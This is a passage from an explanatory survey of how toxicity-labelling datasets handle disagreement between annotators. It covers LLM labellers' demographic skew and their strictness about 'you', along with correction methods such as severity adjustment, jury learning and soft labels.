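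Without a profile, a model might match some groups better than others. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* compared ratings from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, with 219,359 human labels from five datasets. Both models' ratings correlated more strongly with White annotators' average ratings than with Black annotators', and this was the only racial or gender gap that was consistent across all five datasets. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25.

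White annotators outnumbered Black annotators in every dataset, by between two and twenty to one. This made the White annotators' averages less noisy, which by itself would raise their correlation with a model, and probably did in POPQUORN. A regression on individual labels, which avoids this problem, found a much smaller gap between the two groups. If a model matched 60 percent of White annotators' labels, it would match about 57 or 58 percent of Black annotators' labels.

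In the same regression, the models were more likely to match people who had rated a comment as more offensive than its other annotators had, which suggests that the models were fairly strict. Adding this and other factors, such as how much annotators disagreed about a comment, raised the share of variation explained from 1.5 to 21.3 percent. But these factors are calculated from the same labels that the models were meant to match, so they were bound to explain more than demographics did.

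### How a model's habit changes a finding

A labeller's strictness can also distort research about online conversation. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared the labels of seven language models with those of crowd workers. The main data were 1.25 million news comments with their reply threads. The crowd's majority called 7.6 percent of them toxic, but Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22 percent. Much of the difference involved comments that address another person, as with "I recommend you also read this awesome article". Haiku labelled this sentence toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The table covers only comments that the crowd's majority considered non-toxic:

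| Labeller | Flagged, with no "you" or "your" | Flagged, with four or more |
|---|---|---|
| A single crowd worker | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |

People address each other more often further down a thread. With each level of replies, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. By the crowd's standard, a researcher who used Haiku's labels would wrongly conclude that conversations become more toxic as they go deeper.

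The difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's seems to come largely from the word "you" itself. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a sample of about 60,000 comments removed two thirds of the difference. Real hostility that the crowd missed could also explain it, but other crowd workers, who saw the comment that each reply was answering, didn't find a rise either.

Making the model more lenient doesn't solve the problem. Yue had Haiku score the sample from 0 to 100 and counted the highest-scoring comments as toxic, taking as many as the crowd had flagged. Toxicity still rose by 0.23 points per level in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.16 in the crowd's. The bias resembles that of the invented pool that was strict only about a dialect, where no single cutoff could correct the classifier.

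The usual agreement figures don't show the problem either. With the same number of flags, Haiku's scores agreed with the crowd better than those of Gemma, an open model from Google (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). But Gemma's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.22 points per level, which was much closer to the crowd's result than Haiku's was. Labels with a high kappa can still give an inaccurate trend if the remaining errors are concentrated in one part of the conversation.

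### One threshold in place of many

Replacing a pool of annotators with one model removes most of the visible disagreement. When Haiku labelled the sample again, only 2.4 percent of its labels changed. In the earlier notation, the personal deviations $e_j$ disappear and only a common shift $b$ remains, which now belongs to the model. Users of the dataset cannot tell from this consistency whose threshold the labels reflect, although it makes the labels look reliable. Without individual votes, they also cannot see which comments people would dispute.

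However, a model's threshold can vary with the wording of a comment and the layout of the task. Haiku is stricter about comments containing "you", and the seven models that Reiter and colleagues tested flagged different shares of the same tweets when the layout changed. The choice of model matters even more. With the same question about the news comments, Sonnet flagged 27 percent of a sample and Qwen, a small open model, flagged 57 percent of the full set. Choosing a labelling model is therefore like choosing a pool of annotators whom nobody can describe.

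People can check a model for systematic errors without labelling everything themselves. In Yue's simulated audits, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity measured with Haiku. But if the people who supply those labels share a bias, the audit will count labels that reflect it as correct.

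## Ways to correct for differences between annotators

### Subtracting each annotator's severity

The easiest correction uses only the existing labels. If a dataset records who gave each rating, a researcher can estimate how much higher or lower each annotator rates shared posts than the others do, and subtract the difference. The many-facet Rasch model makes this adjustment when it calculates a comment's score. A simpler version adjusts the ratings directly, so if an annotator rates shared posts 0.8 points higher than the others do, the researcher subtracts 0.8 from all of that annotator's ratings.

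An estimate of how an annotator differs from the pool's average is unreliable when it is based on a few ratings, so statisticians usually shrink it towards that average. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling and find it in most of the successful methods they review. If ratings varied randomly as much as POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings do, a researcher would subtract about half of the measured difference for an annotator with three ratings and 94 percent of it for an annotator with 50.

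*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) notes that a toxicity model predicts individuals' ratings far more accurately once it has such an offset for each annotator. The effect on disagreement is smaller. In POPQUORN, differences between comments account for roughly 30 percent of the variation, and differences between annotators, including differences between their groups, account for 19 percent. Removing all the variation between annotators would raise the comments' share to only about 37 percent, so agreement would still be poor.

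Subtraction doesn't remove a shift that the whole pool shares, and it can't correct for annotators who are strict about swearing but lenient about racism. It also treats every departure from the average as an error. If Jana is strict because she recognises coded insults that others miss, the correction removes that knowledge from the labels.

### Changing or reweighting the pool

Dataset builders who think the annotator pool is skewed can give some votes more weight. The usual weight for a group is its desired share of the pool divided by its actual share. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who rated a post belong to the targeted group, and the builders want that group to count for half. Each vote from the group then has a weight of 5, and each other vote has a weight of 0.56. If 60 percent of the group and 30 percent of the other annotators flag the post, weighting raises the flagged share from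 33 to 45 percent.

The new figure depends heavily on ten people, so it is only as precise as an unweighted average of 36 votes. Most datasets have far fewer votes per post. If five annotators were drawn from the same pool for each post, 59 percent of the posts would have no in-group vote to reweight.

ModelCitizens avoids this problem by recruiting more in-group annotators. Suvarna and colleagues' Llama model matched the in-group's judgment on 64.3 percent of the test posts before training on the dataset, 72.3 percent after training on its out-group labels, and 75.2 percent after training on its in-group labels. Training on out-group labels therefore produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that training on in-group labels did.

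The remaining 2.9 points amount to 19 of the 669 test posts. If the two classifiers gave different answers on 100 posts, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Accuracy after in-group training varied from 67.6 percent for posts about Latinos to 85.0 percent for posts about women, though each figure is based on only about 84 posts.

### Writing a rule and training annotators to apply it

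A prescriptive rule is meant to give every annotator the same threshold. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) replaces the question of whether a tweet is toxic or offensive with two narrower ones. Annotators first decide whether the tweet explicitly targets another person or group. They then score its aggression, with one point for items such as slurs and swear words, and half a point for features that intensify aggression, such as commands and rhetorical questions. A tweet counts as toxic only if it is both targeted and aggressive. Tweets in which someone swears about their own bad luck, or an AAE speaker uses a reclaimed slur without targeting anyone, are therefore not toxic.

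Two linguistics students trained in these criteria agreed on 92.5 percent of 400 tweets (a kappa of 0.75). Two people without the criteria agreed on 76.5 percent (0.52). Röttger and colleagues found a similar gain with detailed guidelines, but the evidence here is weaker. The pairs were made up of different people, and one member of the untrained pair studied marketing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the training or a shared background.

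The rule also sets its own threshold, because it treats many ironic or implied attacks as untargeted. A sarcastic insult to a group could therefore go unflagged, however many people found it offensive. Annotators also still have to decide some cases themselves. For example, a tweet whose only aggressive feature is a command scores half a point, but the scale only has levels for scores of 0, 1 and more than 1.

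### Predicting each annotator's labels

Researchers can train a classifier to learn the differences between annotators instead of trying to reduce them. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave a BERT model a separate output layer for each annotator, as Orlikowski and colleagues later did in their baseline. Each layer learns only from its own annotator's labels. To label a new post, the model predicts each annotator's label and takes the majority.

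The researchers tested this on the Gab posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. They scored each model against the majority labels:

| Model | Flags that were correct | Hateful posts found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5 |
| Shared model, one output layer per annotator | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5 |

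The shared model's gain of about two points may be partly due to a better cutoff for flagging posts. The model trained on majority labels flagged 139 posts for every 100 that were hateful, while the shared model flagged 102. Training the shared model took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model and 158 for the separate models.

The predicted votes also show where people are likely to disagree. Their variance averaged 0.170 on posts the model got wrong and 0.049 on posts it got right, so a platform could use the variance to choose posts for human review. The final label still reflects the views of the annotators in the pool, however many votes the model predicts.

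This design needs many labels from each annotator. On an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, it beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four, although the score ranges still overlapped. Giving one output to each cluster of annotators, as Belay and colleagues did, reduces the computation needed for training.

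### Adding annotators' backgrounds

Crowd workers often supply only about 20 labels each, so several recent models also use their demographic details. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, convert each person's full profile into a list of numbers. During training, the profiles of people who give a post the same label move closer together, and the profiles of people who disagree move apart. The table shows how well the models predicted individual labels, measured by F1:

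| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| One output per annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Simple list of demographic details | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin's method | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that demographics contribute substantially, and they dispute the earlier finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that group membership did not help. They think the earlier study failed because it used one characteristic at a time and had too few labels to train a layer for each annotator.

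Zhang and Çöltekin's new results may arise because the model uses detailed profiles to recognise individual annotators, which is the explanation Orlikowski and colleagues found for their own results in 2025. According to the published counts, at least 2,262 of the 2,263 annotators in the hate-speech test set also appeared in training. To rule out this explanation, Zhang and Çöltekin would need to give the same model arbitrary ID numbers instead of profiles, or test it on annotators who were not in the training data.

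The same doubt applies to the model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025). The model contains several small networks, which can specialise in different demographic groups, and uses only a few of them for each rating. On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, it predicted ratings better than the other models tested for every demographic group. But it did worse on a dataset about chatbot safety, where demographics mattered little, and no model was best on all five datasets. Between 40 and 92 percent of the test annotators, depending on the dataset, were also in the training data.

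Xu and colleagues also had a language model rate texts in the role of people from different groups, to make up for a shortage of real annotators. The simulated ratings matched human ones moderately well, and the best way to add them to the training data differed between datasets. Xu and Jurgens warn that such simulations depend heavily on the prompt and model, and can amplify stereotypes.

### Predicting the targeted group's view

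A model that predicts individual ratings can estimate how the people a post targets would rate it, even if few of them labelled posts. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system with two parts. The first predicts which groups a comment may harm. The second predicts a person's rating from the comment, a description of the person and their answers to a survey about online content. Together, they predict how annotators from the targeted groups would rate the comment.

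Fleisig and colleagues tested the system on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data, which has ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions of the targeted group's mean rating were off by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. The system's first part identifies the targeted groups, and if it names the wrong one, the prediction is based on the wrong people. In a hand-checked sample of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58 percent and was at least partly right for 81 percent.

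A short questionnaire predicted individual ratings about as well as full demographics. The error was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.79 with all the demographic details, and also 0.79 with just three facts about each annotator: race, the social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. The last is nearly a direct question about the annotator's offence threshold, so the answer is more useful for predicting ratings than for explaining them.

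### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets the operator of a classifier choose the annotators. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on the same toxicity data to predict how every annotator would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the makeup of a jury, usually of 12 people, for example by race, gender or politics. The program draws annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times and reports the median result.

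In this invented case, a comment contains a slur that members of a community have partly reclaimed. The model's predictions stay the same, and only the jury changes:

| | Predicted ratings | Seats on jury A | Seats on jury B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Half give 1, half give 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Community members | Three quarters give 0, one quarter give 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Average rating | | 1.17 | 0.83 |
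| Outcome, with a cutoff of 1 | | Toxic | Not toxic |

The outcome also depends on which people are picked for the jury. About 13 percent of juries with A's composition and 28 percent of those with B's would decide the other way, so the program draws many juries. It can also find the smallest change that would reverse a decision. On average, replacing three of jury A's outsiders with community members would be enough.

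Jury learning's predictions for individual annotators had an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. This fits the evidence that demographics predict a particular person's ratings poorly. The standard classifier's error was much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were almost equal (0.65 and 0.62).

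Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the dataset's annotators, and the juries changed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions. Annotators had disagreed more about the comments whose outcome changed than about the rest. The study did not test whether the communities' members preferred the new decisions.

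### Training on the spread of votes

Developers can keep information about disagreement without recording who the annotators were. They train the classifier on the share of annotators who flagged a post, called a soft label, instead of on the majority's answer. If that share is $v$ and the classifier predicts $p$, a common measure of the error is the cross-entropy

$$L=-\bigl[v\ln p+(1-v)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

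which is smallest when $p=v$. For a post that six annotators out of ten flagged, $L$ is 0.67 if the classifier predicts 60 percent and 1.85 if it predicts 99 percent. A classifier trained this way learns to be unsure where people are divided.

The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, encourage this approach. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the first edition in 2021 included only one subjective task, judging humour. The second attracted 30 teams. Gajewska (2023), in *eevvgg at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, lists that edition's cross-entropy scores, where lower is better:

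| Labels | Organisers' baseline | Best team | Gajewska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets about Brexit | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Misogyny and sexism in Arabic | 8.91 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 3.48 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Offensive English posts, over 800 annotators | 7.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The improvement over the baseline is large partly because the baseline is so poor. A program that predicted 50 percent for every post would score 0.69 on all four datasets, though the best teams clearly did better than that. The table doesn't show how much they gained from soft labels, because of the poor baseline and because the teams' systems differed in other ways. Gajewska, for example, used each disputed post twice in training, once with each label, so a vote of four to one counted the same as a vote of three to two.

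The third edition, in 2025, broadened the scope again but attracted fewer participants. Xu and Jurgens report a concern about the scoring, because cross-entropy can penalise errors of the same size differently. If nine annotators in ten flag a post, a prediction of 99 percent receives a penalty of 0.47 and one of 81 percent receives 0.36, although both are nine percentage points off.

Soft labels can also be noisy. If 40 percent of a pool would flag a post, three annotators drawn from that pool will all let it pass 22 percent of the time, and the classifier will learn that nobody objects. Even an accurate soft label describes only the pool the annotators came from. Gordon and colleagues add that soft labels show how many people disagree but not who they are, which an operator may need to know before deciding whose view to follow.

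### The cost of knowing who the annotators are

Collecting more votes per post costs more. Annotators of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus earned about 27 cents per comment. At that rate, labelling 20,000 posts would cost about $16,000 with three votes per post and about $108,000 with 20, the number Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos needed for stable estimates of group differences. Recruiting people from particular groups also adds to the cost. Suvarna and colleagues paid their 828 annotators at least $16 an hour for 25 to 28 minutes' work. If each took part once, wages alone came to roughly $6,000 for fewer than 7,000 posts.

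Annotators also give up some privacy. Fleisig and colleagues found that fewer than 9 percent of the different combinations of demographic and survey answers in the toxicity data belonged to more than one person, so removing names does little to hide someone from acquaintances who know a few facts about them. The answers include sexual orientation, and members of a group that the state or other people persecute may be in danger if they identify themselves.

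Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoBERT*, describe each annotator only by their past labels, and report better detection of hate speech than with a standard BERT model. They tested the method on two datasets, one labelled by just 6 annotators and the other by 20. Past labels can show that an annotator is strict about a topic, but not that they belong to the group a post attacks, so a developer who wants that group's view still has to ask annotators whether they belong to it.

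### Whose threshold should count

The choice of method depends on what disagreement between annotators means, which researchers dispute. One side, often called perspectivist, regards disagreement as information that a dataset should keep. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, both because they bear the harm and because they are likely to know more about it. Gordon and colleagues argue that people will never agree on where harassment begins, so every classifier reflects some people's judgments more than others'. They think developers should choose openly whose judgments to favour, instead of leaving the choice to whoever happened to label the data.

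Opponents argue from the position of a platform, which must either remove a post or leave it up. Users can't follow a standard they don't know, and two people who post the same words can reasonably expect the same treatment. Gordon and colleagues let a jury's members change with the subject, so a comment could be removed under one article and allowed under another. Hou also objects that nobody has established how diverse or how large a pool of annotators must be to eliminate bias.

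The two positions are partly compatible. A platform can record disagreement, use it to find the posts on which its rule is unclear, revise the rule, and then apply it to everyone. A fixed jury is also a kind of uniform rule, since it judges every post by the same people's predicted ratings. The remaining dispute is over who should set the threshold when a majority and a targeted minority disagree.

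Some annotators' thresholds for offence reflect prejudice, which is a further problem for methods that keep every view. In the studies by Sap and colleagues, for example, people with more racist beliefs were more lenient about anti-Black posts. A model that predicts each annotator's labels will reproduce these judgments, and a soft label will include them in proportion to their number. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. To exclude such jurors, the operator needs a standard that does not come from the votes.

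A written rule doesn't avoid the problem, since the people who write it have their own thresholds for offence. They can at least publish the rule, so that users can challenge its wording. Gordon and colleagues recommend the same openness about the composition of juries. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and insist that the organisation deploying the classifier remains responsible for them.
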